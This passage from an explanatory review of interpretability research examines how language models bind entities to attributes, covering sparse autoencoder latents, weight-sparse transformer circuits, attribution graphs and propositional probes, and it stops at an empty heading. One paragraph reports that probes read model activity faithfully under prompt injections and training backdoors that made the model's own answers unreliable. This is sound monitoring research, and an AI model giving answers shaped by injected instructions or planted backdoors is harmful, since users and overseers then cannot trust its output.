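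They tested this by steering the model. For each pair, they gave Gemma texts of at least 400 tokens and collected the phrases on which each latent had been active. Gemma then continued the text, and a second language model judged which latent's phrases the continuation resembled more, or marked it as unclear. To steer towards one latent, the researchers removed the activity along the pair's line and added that latent's direction at twice its strength earlier in the text.

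Sun and colleagues then counted how often steering, when it changed the judgement, changed it in the intended direction. If steering had no effect, about half of these changes should be in the intended direction by chance. They classified a pair as context-binding if more than 75% were. Two of their examples, in layers 12 and 13, reached 76.5% and 81.5%. They analysed only pairs with at least 40 changes, so a score of 75% would be about three standard deviations above chance if the changes were independent. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain these results, even though the researchers picked the best of many pairs.

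Next, they had the judge compare the continuations with phrases from other texts that had activated the same latents. The table shows the range for the eleven highest-scoring pairs.

| Source of the example phrases | Share of "unclear" judgements |
|---|---|
| The text that Gemma was continuing | 2.4% to 5.1% |
| Other texts | 53% to 80% |

We would expect this large difference if the latents had a different meaning in each text. However, a continuation about casinos usually won't resemble any phrase in a list about healthcare, whatever the latent means. Sun and colleagues note that descriptions of any SAE latent may fit the particular text too closely. A useful comparison would be the share of "unclear" judgements for latents with a general but known meaning, such as formal or informal style.

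The latents might also represent general properties that are hard to name. For example, suppose one latent represented "background information" and its opposite represented "recent events". The first would be active on casino facts and healthcare, and the second on the search for a buyer and the press conference. Steering towards background information in the casino text would produce more casino facts, because those are its background information. Both interpretations therefore predict that steering works and that the topics differ from text to text. Sun and colleagues say they can't rule out a general property.

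Changing the order of topics could distinguish the two interpretations. If the latents are registers that the model fills in order, swapping two passages should also swap the latents that respond to them. If the latents represent a general property, each passage should keep its latent.

Even if dense latents are registers, tracking a topic is different from pairing entities with attributes. In "Alice lives in France, Bob lives in Thailand", the topic stays the same, but France and Thailand need different marks. A latent active throughout the sentence can't distinguish them by being on or off, although its strength could differ between them. Sun and colleagues say only that dense subspaces may play a role similar to that of known binding mechanisms, and that their results don't directly prove this.

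### What an SAE does with a continuous mark

No published study appears to have trained or tested an SAE specifically on the subspace that a language model uses for binding. But research on other continuous quantities suggests what such a study would find.

Suppose that the marks are evenly spread over a circle of radius 1, and that the SAE reconstructs each mark exactly from the two nearest latents. With $n$ latents evenly spaced around the circle, each latent is active for $2/n$ of the marks. The sum of the activations, which the basic SAE penalises, is on average

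$$\frac{n}{\pi}\tan\frac{\pi}{n}$$

| Latents around the circle | Active at once | Share of marks on which each is active | Average sum of activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 50% | 1.27 |
| 8 | 2 | 25% | 1.05 |
| 24 | 2 | 8% | 1.01 |

By the usual 10% definition, all the latents are dense when there are four of them and none are when there are 24, even though the model's code is the same. If only 30% of tokens have a mark, the latents would be active on 15%, 7.5% and 2.5% of tokens. The density of latents therefore depends partly on how many the SAE uses for the mark.

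Using more latents reduces the penalty slightly, so training can favour many rare latents over a few dense ones. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, found this in SAEs trained on points from a circle. As the SAEs used more latents, they covered the circle with smaller arcs, and their loss kept falling gradually until they had used dozens. In theory, this can use up much of an SAE's capacity. In one simulation, an SAE with 100 million latents learned only 3 million features because it used most of its latents on a single common feature with many values.

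However, when Michaud and colleagues let the points vary in their distance from the centre, the SAEs did not divide the space this way and stopped improving early. Dividing a straight line through zero would also bring little benefit. All points on the same side of zero have the same direction, so two opposed latents can represent the line exactly, and extra latents would not reduce the sum of activations. An SAE would therefore tend to represent a straight order line with two dense latents and a curved one with many latents that are active less often.

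Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish three ways a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can represent a quantity that varies within a few dimensions. In compact capture, the same small group of latents represents every value. In shattering, separate latents cover separate ranges of values. In dilution, many overlapping latents are active, and no small group covers the whole quantity. In their experiments with artificial data, the SAEs came closest to compact capture when about four latents could be active at once, and did worse with fewer or more.

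They prove that an idealised decoder achieves compact capture of a quantity in $k$ dimensions if, among other conditions, the inner product of every two latents' directions is below $1/(2k-1)$ in absolute value. This limit is 1/3 for two dimensions and about 0.05 for ten. Even 32,768 random directions in 4,096 dimensions would include pairs with inner products of about 0.1. Opposed pairs, whose inner product is close to −1, violate the condition by a wide margin. Compact capture may still occur in such dictionaries, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

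Bhalla and colleagues then trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1-8B, with between 64 and 256 latents active at once. For each of several continuous concepts, such as age, temperature, days of the week and years, they added the most useful latents one at a time and measured how well these reconstructed the activity. Reconstruction kept improving even when there were many more latents than dimensions the concept occupied, so the SAEs were mostly in the dilution regime. For years, some latents tracked the last digit and were active for one year in every ten, while others tracked the decade.

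An SAE might therefore represent order marks with many overlapping latents, each for a few neighbouring places in a list. The places may also be unevenly spaced. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) reports that the model's signals for which stated fact to retrieve are closer together in the middle of a list, so a latent for that region might cover several places. The marks also shift between subject areas, as Dai and colleagues found for their grid of entities and relations. An SAE could therefore learn separate latents for cities and jobs, and each would activate even more rarely.

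An SAE might also fail to capture binding signals, leaving them in its reconstruction error. Smith and colleagues found evidence that SAEs lose useful information. They trained linear probes to detect harmful requests, and the probes performed worse on new kinds of prompts when they used the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations.

### The missing experiment

The most direct test would apply the removal method of Sun and colleagues to the marks. Researchers would estimate the binding subspace from several kinds of text, remove it from a middle layer's activity and check whether the model now confuses its pairings. If it doesn't, the removal may have missed part of the signal. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that models can use not only order but also a word's identity and pointers to the answer, so removing the order marks alone might not be enough.

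They would then train two SAEs with the same settings on the model's activity on ordinary text, one with the subspace intact and one with it removed. They would train a third on activity with a different subspace removed, matched for number of dimensions and approximate variance. They should also repeat the training with several random starting values, because individual dense latents change between runs.

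| How the original SAE represents the marks | Expected change after removal and retraining |
|---|---|
| A few dense latents | Slightly fewer dense latents |
| Many rarer latents for different ranges | As many dense latents, but a group of rarer ones disappears |
| Not at all | About the same latents, but a smaller reconstruction error |

The effect on the number of dense latents would be small. Lee and colleagues found that order takes up two or three dimensions in the attention heads they studied. If the residual stream uses about as many, one opposed pair of latents per dimension would add up to only four to six dense latents. The published SAE for Gemma's last layer had about a hundred, so variation between training runs could easily mask a loss of four. It would be better to look for latents whose directions lie mostly within the binding subspace.

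Rarer latents for different ranges would be harder to find, because latents for neighbouring ranges don't have to point in similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues had more success with patterns of activity. They set $s_i = 1$ if latent $i$ is active and $s_i = -1$ if it is not, and fitted the model

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big)$$

Here $h_i$ accounts for how often each latent is active. $J_{ij}$ is positive if two latents tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other, after accounting for the other latents. Latents for different ranges of one mark should have a strongly negative $J_{ij}$. Bhalla and colleagues used this method without labels to recover groups of latents for temperature, colour and political bias. But they consider it an unreliable workaround because many latents respond to more than one thing.

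Without using an SAE, researchers could also measure how often the model uses the marks in ordinary text, so the result wouldn't depend on how an SAE divides them into latents. They would project each token's activity onto the binding subspace and record how often the projection differs clearly from its value at tokens that mention no entity or attribute.

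## Can a network trained to be sparse still bind variables?

An SAE gives a sparse description of a network's activity but leaves the network's weights dense. Researchers can test whether binding needs dense connections by training a network with only a few nonzero weights. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), and one circuit they found links a variable in a program to the type of its value.

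### Training with few nonzero weights

Their models are small transformers, similar to GPT-2, trained to predict Python code. After every training step, the researchers set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. They began with dense matrices and usually lowered the number of nonzero entries over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

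They also limited activity, though much less strictly. About a quarter of the values that each layer reads, computes or writes can be nonzero, and the residual stream itself has no such limit. These models therefore test connection sparsity much more severely than population sparsity.

To find circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks, each with two possible continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quote. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model that could still do the task when they froze everything else at its average activity. They measured a circuit's size by its number of nonzero weights. The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same loss on ordinary code. Deleting a circuit from the full model severely impaired the model's performance on the task.

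The circuit for closing strings has only nine weights. One neuron detects an opening quote, another distinguishes double from single quotes, and an attention head finds the quote and copies its type to the end of the string. This task doesn't require binding, because there is only one quote to match.

### From a variable's name to its type

In Python, a program adds an item to a set with `.add` and extends a string with `+=`. In another task, the code contains either `current = set()` or `current = ""`, and the model has to choose the right continuation when `current` comes up again. Gao and colleagues describe two steps:

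1. A head in layer 4, which attends to recent tokens, copies the name `current` onto the token `set()` or `""`.
2. At the later `current`, a head in layer 6 uses the name as its query. The query matches the copy of the name at `set()` or `""`, and the head brings the type back from there.

This is the lexical mechanism that ordinary language models also use.

The two heads use four query-key channels and three value channels, where a channel is a single coordinate. 100 nonzero weights connect these seven channels to the rest of the network. In a dense model with 2,048 residual channels, the width of most models in the study, the seven channels would have more than 20,000 connections.

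### One variable and two types

A trained network can thus match a name and fetch its value through few connections, which is evidence against the claim that binding inherently needs dense weights. But the task is very easy. The variable always has the same name, and its value is either a set or a string. If the code contains no other sets or strings, a model could solve the task without binding, by checking whether `set()` occurs anywhere. It could only confuse two variables if the second one holds the other type.

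The circuit seems like it would work for more variables. After `current = set()` and `label = ""`, the two value tokens would contain copies of different names, and a query for `current` would match only one of them. As with binding IDs, the copies stay at separate tokens and are never summed into one vector. The network could use the same weights for every variable, so a program with more variables would not require more connections.

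If there were more possible names than query-key channels in a head, some names would have to share channels. Suppose each name activates 4 of a head's 16 channels (16 is the usual number in these models). There are 1,820 such patterns, and two random ones share one channel on average. The token with the right name would then score 4, and a token with another name would score about 1. This would take a few weights for each name and none for particular combinations of a name and a type. However, about 3% of the other names would share three channels with the right one and score 3, so a program with many variables could still cause errors.

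Some of the other tasks do involve several names. In one version of the set-or-string task, the name changes from one pair of prompts to the next, and Gao and colleagues mention that part of the circuit copies the name. In other tasks, the model has to swap two variables or copy each argument's name in a class definition. Gao and colleagues don't explain these circuits, so it is unclear whether they work like the one for `current`.

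Even that circuit is only partly understood. Gao and colleagues say they "believe" it works as described, and they doubt that anyone could understand it without examples from the task. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a post about the same research, calls the behaviour variable binding. It says such circuits are harder to explain completely, but that partial explanations still predict what the model does.

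### Two names in one sentence

*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) comes closest to a test with two entities. Drori trained weight-sparse models on simple stories and gave them sentences like "when Rita was at the store, Leo urged", which should continue with a pronoun for the person named first. When one person is a woman and the other a man, the model has to use the gender of the right one. The largest model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 89%, counting only "him" and "her".

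In a smaller model, Drori found a circuit that does this using the order of the names. An attention head attends most strongly to the beginning of the sentence, so it mainly picks up the gender of the first name. This is simpler than binding a variable, because Rita's gender is the same in every text and only her position in the sentence varies.

Pruning can also find shortcuts that the full model doesn't rely on. Drori pruned the largest model 100 times, always using sentences with one woman and one man, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits failed almost completely on sentences with two people of the same gender, where the full model still gave the correct pronoun a probability of 81%. A circuit that chose the opposite of the second person's gender would fail in this way.

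In another circuit, a unit tracked the first person's gender after pruning but not in the full model. Drori fixed the removed parts at zero, while Gao and colleagues fixed them at their average activity, a method Drori thinks may give more faithful circuits. Gao and colleagues also checked their descriptions by patching individual activations. But they acknowledge that their circuits don't meet the strictest tests of faithfulness, so the full model may track `current` in other ways too.

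Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) report a less encouraging result in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*. They trained a sparse model the size of GPT-2 small and tested it on four tasks, two of which require retrieving a name from the text. In one, the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In the other, it must name the next argument in a function's documentation.

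| Task | Effect of removing the selected circuit from the sparse model |
|---|---|
| Choosing a later year | Impaired the task |
| Choosing a pronoun for a name | Impaired the task |
| Naming the person who received something | Almost none, or a slight improvement |
| Naming the next argument | Almost none, or a slight improvement |

This could mean that sparse training makes it harder to retrieve names, but there are other explanations. The model may never have learned the two tasks, in which case there was no ability to remove, or it may have had backup ways of doing them. It was also not very sparse, since about a third of its weights were nonzero, and it trained on only 2.9 billion tokens.

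Yan and colleagues also rewrote the dense matrices of the original GPT-2 as products of sparse ones. This version had the same number of nonzero weights, 26.8 million, and nearly the same loss, and its circuits passed the removal test on all four tasks. So 26.8 million nonzero weights can support name retrieval, at least when a model has first learned it with dense weights. But the product of two sparse matrices can be dense, so this version is sparse only if one counts the units between the two matrices.

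Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set one weight at a time to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule describing those places, and the researchers checked it on new text. The rules passed the strictest test for about 15% of the nonzero weights in a sparse model from Gao and colleagues and 10% in one from Drori, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models.

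These percentages are weak evidence about binding. The researchers sampled only weights in the layers of neurons between attention layers, whereas the circuit for `current` consists of attention heads. They also showed the language model only eight tokens on either side of each affected place. That window would make it hard to describe a weight that matters when a variable was assigned a set 50 tokens earlier.

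### Why sparse models cost so much

Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, in training and in use. If the gap exists because dense weights are a better way to compute, binding may be one of the things they do better. But the gap could also come from hardware and training methods that don't suit sparse weights.

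Much of the inefficiency of sparse networks seems to come from the hardware. Graphics processors multiply matrices in large, regular blocks, so they can't skip scattered zeros. On Nvidia's H100, the matrix units perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the more flexible units that can handle scattered weights. Gao and colleagues argue that even specialised chips could not close this speed gap, because they would need extra space for wiring between arbitrary points.

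Training a sparse network causes further problems. The optimiser still computes dense gradients, many neurons stop activating, and the search for which weights to keep is inefficient.

As a rough calculation, suppose that compute is proportional to the total number of weights, including zeros, and that a sparse model and a dense one process the same amount of text. If the sparse model uses 1,000 times as much compute, it has 1,000 times as many weights. If one in 1,000 of its weights is nonzero, the two models have the same number of nonzero weights, and all the extra compute is spent multiplying by zero.

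The scaling results are compatible with this. When Gao and colleagues made a model larger but kept its number of nonzero weights fixed, its loss fell and its circuits got smaller. Making a model of fixed size sparser raised its loss, but it also left the model with fewer nonzero weights to compute with.

Some evidence supports the view that dense computation is better in itself. Circuits for harder tasks still contained units that served several purposes, and Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition among small groups of units might be "fundamentally advantageous". Newgas's small networks also tended to learn dense weights for computing conjunctions, because averaging over many neurons reduced the error.

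Other kinds of sparsity require a much smaller increase in network size to keep the same loss. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained small models on children's stories and limited how many neurons could be active in each layer. Their main model uses 8 of 8,192 neurons per layer for each token and has the same loss as a dense model with 1,024. According to a formula they fitted to 35 models, reducing the active neurons from 64 to 8 requires only about 2.3 times as many total neurons to keep the loss constant.

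Attention between tokens can also be very sparse. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2025) trained existing models further with a penalty on every connection from one token to another.

| Model | Connections between tokens that remained | Loss before | Target loss for the sparse model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.22% | 3.48 | 3.50 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.44% | 2.25 | 2.29 |

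Both models ended within 0.01 of their targets. The sparse GPT-2 could still continue a repeated string of 18 letters, and it used far fewer attention heads than before. Models usually do this task much as the sparse model tracks `current`. An earlier head copies each letter onto the next token, and a later head matches it. These models' weights remained dense, so the results suggest that looking up information from a few tokens barely hurts performance, and that making the weights sparse hurts it more.

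All these losses are averages over ordinary text, in which few tokens may depend on binding. Gao and colleagues found that sparse and dense models predict largely the same tokens poorly, with a correlation about as strong as that between two dense models trained from different starting values. A large, general weakness in binding might have lowered this correlation, but a weakness limited to rare tokens would hardly affect it.

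### A test with several variables

No published study appears to have tested a weight-sparse model on several variables at once. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* uses a suitable task with an ordinary transformer. Each program sets variables equal to numbers or to other variables, and the model has to find the value of one variable. This can mean following a chain of up to four assignments while ignoring other chains.

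Researchers could train sparse models on such programs and count the nonzero weights in the circuit as they add variables. If the circuit for `current` generalises, its size should depend on the number of possible names and perhaps the length of the chains, but hardly at all on the number of variables in a program. If binding needs dense connections, the circuit should grow with the number of variables or, if the number of weights is fixed, accuracy should fall while a dense model with the same loss still succeeds. The programs used for pruning would have to include the same variables with their values swapped, to avoid shortcuts like the one Drori found.

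Larger models would be difficult to test. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that researchers still struggle to keep sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

But a first test needs no new training, because OpenAI has released the model with the `current` circuit as *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025*. Gao and colleagues used their explanation of a different circuit, which counts open brackets, to correctly predict that very long lists would mislead the model. The explanation of the `current` circuit also predicts a mistake. In `current, label = set(), ""`, the most recent name before `set()` is `label`, so a head that copies recent names could bind the set to `label` instead of `current`.

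## What can sparse decomposition explain about reasoning over context?

The prediction about `current` and `label` was possible because Gao and colleagues knew which part of a small network copies a name and which part matches it. Researchers more often explain a large language model's answer by listing the sparse features that were active when the model gave it. If the question is who lives where, such a list leaves out the most important step, which is linking each person to a place.

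### Two texts with the same concepts

An ideal SAE would find the same concepts in "Alice lives in France, Bob lives in Thailand" and "Alice lives in Thailand, Bob lives in France": Alice, Bob, France, Thailand and living somewhere. The table shows how much a description must contain for a reader to work out where Alice lives.

| Description of the activity | Differs between the texts? | Shows where Alice lives? |
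|---|---|---|
| Concepts active anywhere in the text | No | No |
| Concepts and marks active anywhere | No | No |
| Concepts and marks at each token | Yes | No |
| Concepts and marks at each token, plus the rule that matches marks | Yes | Yes |

A list of concepts and marks is the same for both texts, as is the sum of binding IDs, unless the list also records which token each concept and mark appears on.

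This still doesn't settle who lives in France. Suppose the mark is 1 for the first person and the first country, and −1 for the second of each. Attention adds $g\,b\,b'$ to the score, where $b$ is the mark of the person in the question and $b'$ is the mark of a country. If $g$ is positive, a question about Alice favours the first country, and if $g$ is negative, it favours the second. Two models could have the same activity while reading the text and give opposite answers, because the pairing depends on the weights that compare the marks as well as on the marks.

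Wattenberg and Viégas note that binding IDs may encode information by reference instead of by value. A latent for "first attribute" doesn't correspond to anything the text is about, so a researcher looking for meaningful latents could easily dismiss it.

### Attribution graphs hold attention fixed

Anthropic's researchers explain a model's individual answers with attribution graphs. The nodes are sparse features from transcoders, which replace the layers of neurons between attention layers. The edges show how much one feature contributed to another. To keep these contributions linear, they hold every attention weight at the value it had on the text being analyzed.

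For "Where does Alice live?", such a graph would presumably have a strong edge from a "France" feature at the token "France" to the answer "France". If the countries were swapped, the edge would run from a "Thailand" feature to the answer "Thailand". Both graphs would be correct, but neither would explain why attention selected that country's token, which is the step that uses the binding.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* that this gap makes the graphs useless for many prompts. In one of their examples, Claude 3.5 Haiku continues "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph showed only that this "Sally" came from the earlier one.

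### Attention scores as sums over pairs of features

To fill the gap, Kamath and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream at every layer. If $x_q$ is the residual stream at the token that asks and $x_k$ at a token it can attend to, each is a sum of features plus a bias and an error. With $M = W_Q^\top W_K$ as before, the attention score becomes

$$x_q^\top M x_k = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, a'_j\; u_i^\top M u_j + \text{terms with biases and errors}$$

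Here $a_i$ and $a'_j$ are the strengths of features $i$ and $j$ at the two tokens. Each term in the sum belongs to one pair of features, so researchers can sort the terms by size and see which pairs raised or lowered the score.

They also need to know which attention heads matter for a given edge of the graph. For a source feature $s$ and a target feature $t$ in the next layer, head $h$ contributes

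$$a_s\, a_t\, \big(v_t^\top O_h V_h v_s\big)\, \alpha_h$$

where $v_s$ and $v_t$ are the features' directions, $V_h$ and $O_h$ are the head's value and output matrices, and $\alpha_h$ is its attention from one token to the other. This only works between neighbouring layers. With 16 heads per layer, a signal that passes through one head in each of five layers can take more than a million routes. The price of having features at every layer is that the contributions through the layers of neurons are no longer linear, so an explanation may hold only for one particular text.

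In the "Aunt Sally" example, the important heads responded to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from the "Sally" token, but only when computing these heads' scores, the model named other typical aunts instead. Earlier heads had brought the information about "Aunt" to the "Sally" token. The circuit for `current` works similarly.

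In an example with a longer name, the model had seen "Aunt Mary Sue" and had to complete "Aunt Mary" with "Sue". "Mary" features at the last token matched "token after Mary" features at "Sue", and "name of an aunt or uncle" features at the two tokens matched each other. The "Mary" and "name of an aunt or uncle" features did not interact strongly, so the two matches contributed separately.

In a third example, the model had to say whether a banana is yellow. Some heads had higher scores when the colour matched the fruit, and others when it didn't. Replacing "yellow" features with "red" ones in these heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

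Interventions support these explanations of attention. But the banana example depends on what the model learned about bananas in training, and the aunt examples depend on recognisable words and titles. None of these examples requires matching one arbitrary mark with another, as the text about Alice and Bob may do. Kamath and colleagues list entity binding as future work.

The explanations are also spread over many heads. To change the model's behaviour in the "Aunt Sally" example, Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of all heads. They suspect that later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending to a token. When they froze the attention of the other heads, they had to intervene on fewer than half as many. A correct list of feature pairs for one head may therefore cover only a small part of how the model finds the answer.

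### The largest term may not decide the answer

A high score doesn't guarantee much attention, because the tokens compete. Take these invented scores for the question about Alice:

| Pair of features | Score at "France" | Score at "Thailand" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Asks for a place" and "country" | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| "First entity" and the country's mark | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Total | 8 | 5 | 3 |

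The first pair is the largest at both tokens. It explains why the model attends to countries, but not why it attends more to France than to the other country. The difference of 3 comes entirely from the marks and gives France 95% of the attention the two countries share. Without the marks, each would get half.

To study binding, researchers should attribute the difference between two attention scores rather than each score separately. Kamath and colleagues can look up the contributions at every token, including negative ones, but cannot automatically find which contributions are important. Lee and colleagues' low-rank method already starts from a difference between matching and non-matching keys.

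If an SAE leaves the marks in its reconstruction error, the sum is still exact, but the part that decides between France and Thailand has no label. This happened with a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War. "Correct answer" features made the model attend to the right option, and injecting them into a wrong option changed the answer, but reconstruction errors hid much of where those features came from.

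### Reading pairings with propositional probes

*Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) describes an earlier method that decodes the pairings directly, turning a model's activity into statements such as LivesIn(Alice, France). The experiments used the instruction-trained model Tulu-2-13b and texts about two people, each with a country, an occupation and a favourite food.

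They first built a probe for each kind of word. The country probe has one vector for each country, which is the average activity for that country minus the average over all countries. At each token, the probe picks the country whose vector has the largest inner product with the activity, or none if all are below a threshold. The rest of the procedure is a lookup:

1. Find all tokens at which the name probe detects a name.
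2. Find all tokens at which one of the other probes detects a country, an occupation or a food.
3. For each of these, compare its activity with the activity at every name, and pair it with the most similar one.

The comparison in the last step uses only a binding subspace, where Alice and France should be similar because they belong together. To find this subspace, Feng and colleagues used a method based on the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives. This makes sense because, if an attention score contains $b^\top M b'$, differentiating it with respect to both marks gives the matrix $M$. Terms with only one of the marks disappear, which leaves the part of the score that can match them.

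The propositional probes were trained on simple template sentences and tested on short stories and Spanish translations. They were scored with the Jaccard index, which is the number of statements in both the decoded set and the true set divided by the number in either. Each text has six true statements. A probe that found every word but paired the words at random would score about 0.36 on average, so the index penalises wrong pairings. The probes came within 10% of the score from simply asking the model.

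They also tested three cases in which the model's answers were unreliable: prompt injections (instructions hidden in the text), backdoors planted in training, and gender bias. The decoded statements were more faithful to the text than the model's own answers. This is useful for monitoring, but it means that a correct pairing in the model's activity doesn't always explain the answer, because something later in the model can override it.

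The procedure gives each country token exactly one person, so "Alice and Bob live in France" would yield only one statement. It also infers the relation from the kind of word, so it can't distinguish where Alice lives from where she was born. The grid of entities and relations that Dai and colleagues found could solve this second problem. They point out that most earlier work on binding used very short texts with few entities.

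Texts that describe changes are harder still. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* probed for the contents of several boxes after objects had moved. In Llama-3.1-70B, the last token's residual stream did not contain the current state of all the boxes. A decoder for such texts therefore has to combine information from several tokens. If the model itself combines this information only when a question requires it, there may be no complete list of the boxes' contents to decode.

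### Echoes and relations between tokens

Wattenberg and Viégas describe two ways in which relational codes can mislead a search for features. The first is that one concept can appear as several features. Suppose that an attention layer adds information about the previous token to each token:

$$t_i' = t_i + A\,t_{i-1}$$

Suppose a model represents toxic content with the direction $v$ and toxic content in the previous token with $Av$, where $A$ is a random matrix. The two directions are nearly orthogonal, so an SAE would learn a separate latent for each. Wattenberg and Viégas call directions like $Av$ "echo features". For $m$ concepts, the SAE would learn $2m$ latents.

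Echoes can make interventions fail. A probe trained on a harmless last word might find only $Av$ and still detect toxic text well. But removing $Av$ would leave $v$, and the model might rely more on $v$ to choose the next word. The best direction for reading a concept could therefore differ from the best direction for changing the model's behaviour.

Nesting produces more echoes. Wattenberg and Viégas consider a code for trees in which a node with two children has the vector $M_1 c_1 + M_2 c_2$. After three levels of branching, the tree has eight positions at the bottom, each with its own product of matrices, so 1,000 concepts could have 8,000 echoes at that level alone. It is an open question how closely real networks follow this idealised picture.

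An echo can be the feature needed to represent binding. In the lexical mechanism, the token "France" receives a copy of Alice's identity. An SAE might have one latent for "Alice" and another for "belongs with Alice". The second latent identifies the person directly, whereas a latent for "first attribute" has to be matched with something else to identify her. A researcher who merged the "Alice" and "belongs with Alice" latents as duplicates would lose the pairing between Alice and France.

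The second danger is that a search can completely miss some relations, which Wattenberg and Viégas call "dark matter". Some relations may exist only between tokens. In the language model BERT, for example, the relative position of two words' vectors indicates how far apart the words are in the sentence's grammatical tree. A dictionary that describes each vector separately doesn't naturally represent such a relation.

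### Adding marks and feature pairs to the list

Researchers could respond to these problems by keeping sparse features and extending the description. They would include latents for marks and echoes, record the token where each occurs, and explain attention by pairs of features. The attention score is an exact sum over these pairs, plus biases and errors, so the method can in principle cover binding. Results from Claude 3.5 Haiku show that this approach can produce explanations people can understand and test.

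However, any set of directions gives an exact sum, including the individual coordinates of the residual stream. A sparse decomposition gives a better explanation only if few of the terms are important and each of those means something. With 100 active latents at each of two tokens, there are already 10,000 terms for each head.

Graded marks make this worse. If an SAE divides the order of entities into 20 ranges and the order of attributes into another 20, there are 400 possible pairs of marks. Each pair has its own entry in a table of weights, and no single entry shows that the model gives more weight to marks that are close together. Researchers could group the latents and describe the table as a whole, but then their explanation would rely on groups of latents rather than individual ones.

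### Subspaces as units of explanation

A second view is that explanations need low-rank subspaces as well as sparse features. Suppose that the 20 marks lie on a circle at angles $\theta_k$ and that attention compares them by their cosine. Then

$$\cos(\theta_k - \theta_j) = \cos\theta_k \cos\theta_j + \sin\theta_k \sin\theta_j$$

Two products reproduce all 400 entries of the table. They also show the rule and predict what happens to a mark halfway between two known marks.

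This fits the low-rank subspaces that Lee and colleagues found in attention heads. In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) also look for low-dimensional features that heads write into tokens and read from them. Few such subspaces need to be in use on any one token, so the decomposition could still be sparse even though its units are subspaces rather than single directions.

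Finding the subspaces is the difficult part, since the method of Lee and colleagues finds only those that researchers define in advance. Wattenberg and Viégas warn that different channels in the residual stream may overlap, with no clear geometric boundary between them. Researchers still need features as well as subspaces. The order subspace is the same for both texts about Alice and Bob, so they also need the coordinates at the token "France" and a feature that identifies France.

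### Decomposing weights instead of activity

Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025) argue in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* that decomposing activations layer by layer may be the wrong approach. They distinguish features of the activations, which describe patterns in the data well, from features of the model, which its computations use. A sparse autoencoder finds the first kind, which may not match the second.

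Their main example of compositional structure is a model that represents red and blue squares and circles. Its later layers read colour and shape separately. An SAE with four latents can use one for each combination, such as "red square", or one for each property. Training favours the combinations because they need only one active latent at a time instead of two.

The same could happen at the token "France". An SAE could learn "France as first attribute" as a single latent instead of one latent for France and one for the mark. With 1,000 places and ten marks, this would take 10,000 latents instead of 1,010, but a large SAE could have that many. Its latents would look like a conjunctive code even if the model handled places and marks separately.

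SAEs sometimes learn separate features instead of combinations. If three features are active in each of two groups, representing them separately takes six active latents, while representing their combinations takes nine. Chughtai and Bushnaq argue that the number of active latents determines which version the SAE learns in both cases, while the model may use whichever version is more convenient for its later computations.

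Activity can also vary in ways that the network doesn't use. For example, ten neurons together approximate $x^2$, and the next layer reads only the one combination of them that gives the result. The other nine directions also vary with the input, so an SAE may describe them in detail. Finding the important direction requires looking at the next layer's weights.

In the comments on the post, one reader objected that the level of detail doesn't matter much, because the effect of "red" is just what "red square" and "red circle" have in common, and researchers can reconstruct it from what later layers do. The reply was that this reconstruction is the entire purpose of a decomposition, and that one could equally well start from single neurons. Another reader suggested testing latents by changing them and watching the output. The reply was that this can show that a latent has an effect, but does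 little to distinguish the model's own feature from a similar direction.

Chughtai and Bushnaq propose several remedies, including methods that use information from more than one layer. The most radical is parameter decomposition, which splits the weights themselves into parts, for example

$$W = \sum_c W_c$$

such that the parts are simple and only a few of them matter on any one input. Apollo Research, where they wrote the post, was working on this at the time. The obvious difficulty is size, since a model has far more weights than values in its activity.

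Lists of active features can't show the binding rule that matches "first entity" with "first attribute", because that rule is in the weights. A successful decomposition would isolate it as one simple part. Yan and colleagues found name-retrieval circuits in their sparse version of GPT-2, which offers some indirect support, but the removal tests don't show whether any part corresponds to a matching rule.

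Another reader of the post raised the more basic objection that one can know all the weights of a classifier that separates A from B without knowing what A and B are. The same problem arises with the text about Alice and Bob. The weights are identical when the countries are swapped, and the model probably uses the same parts of them. Decomposing the weights could explain how the model finds the bound country, but identifying that country as France still requires the activity. Chughtai and Bushnaq say that their argument isn't conclusive. For binding, it supports the claim that weights are needed more strongly than the claim that activity is the wrong place to look.

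### How to test a decomposition

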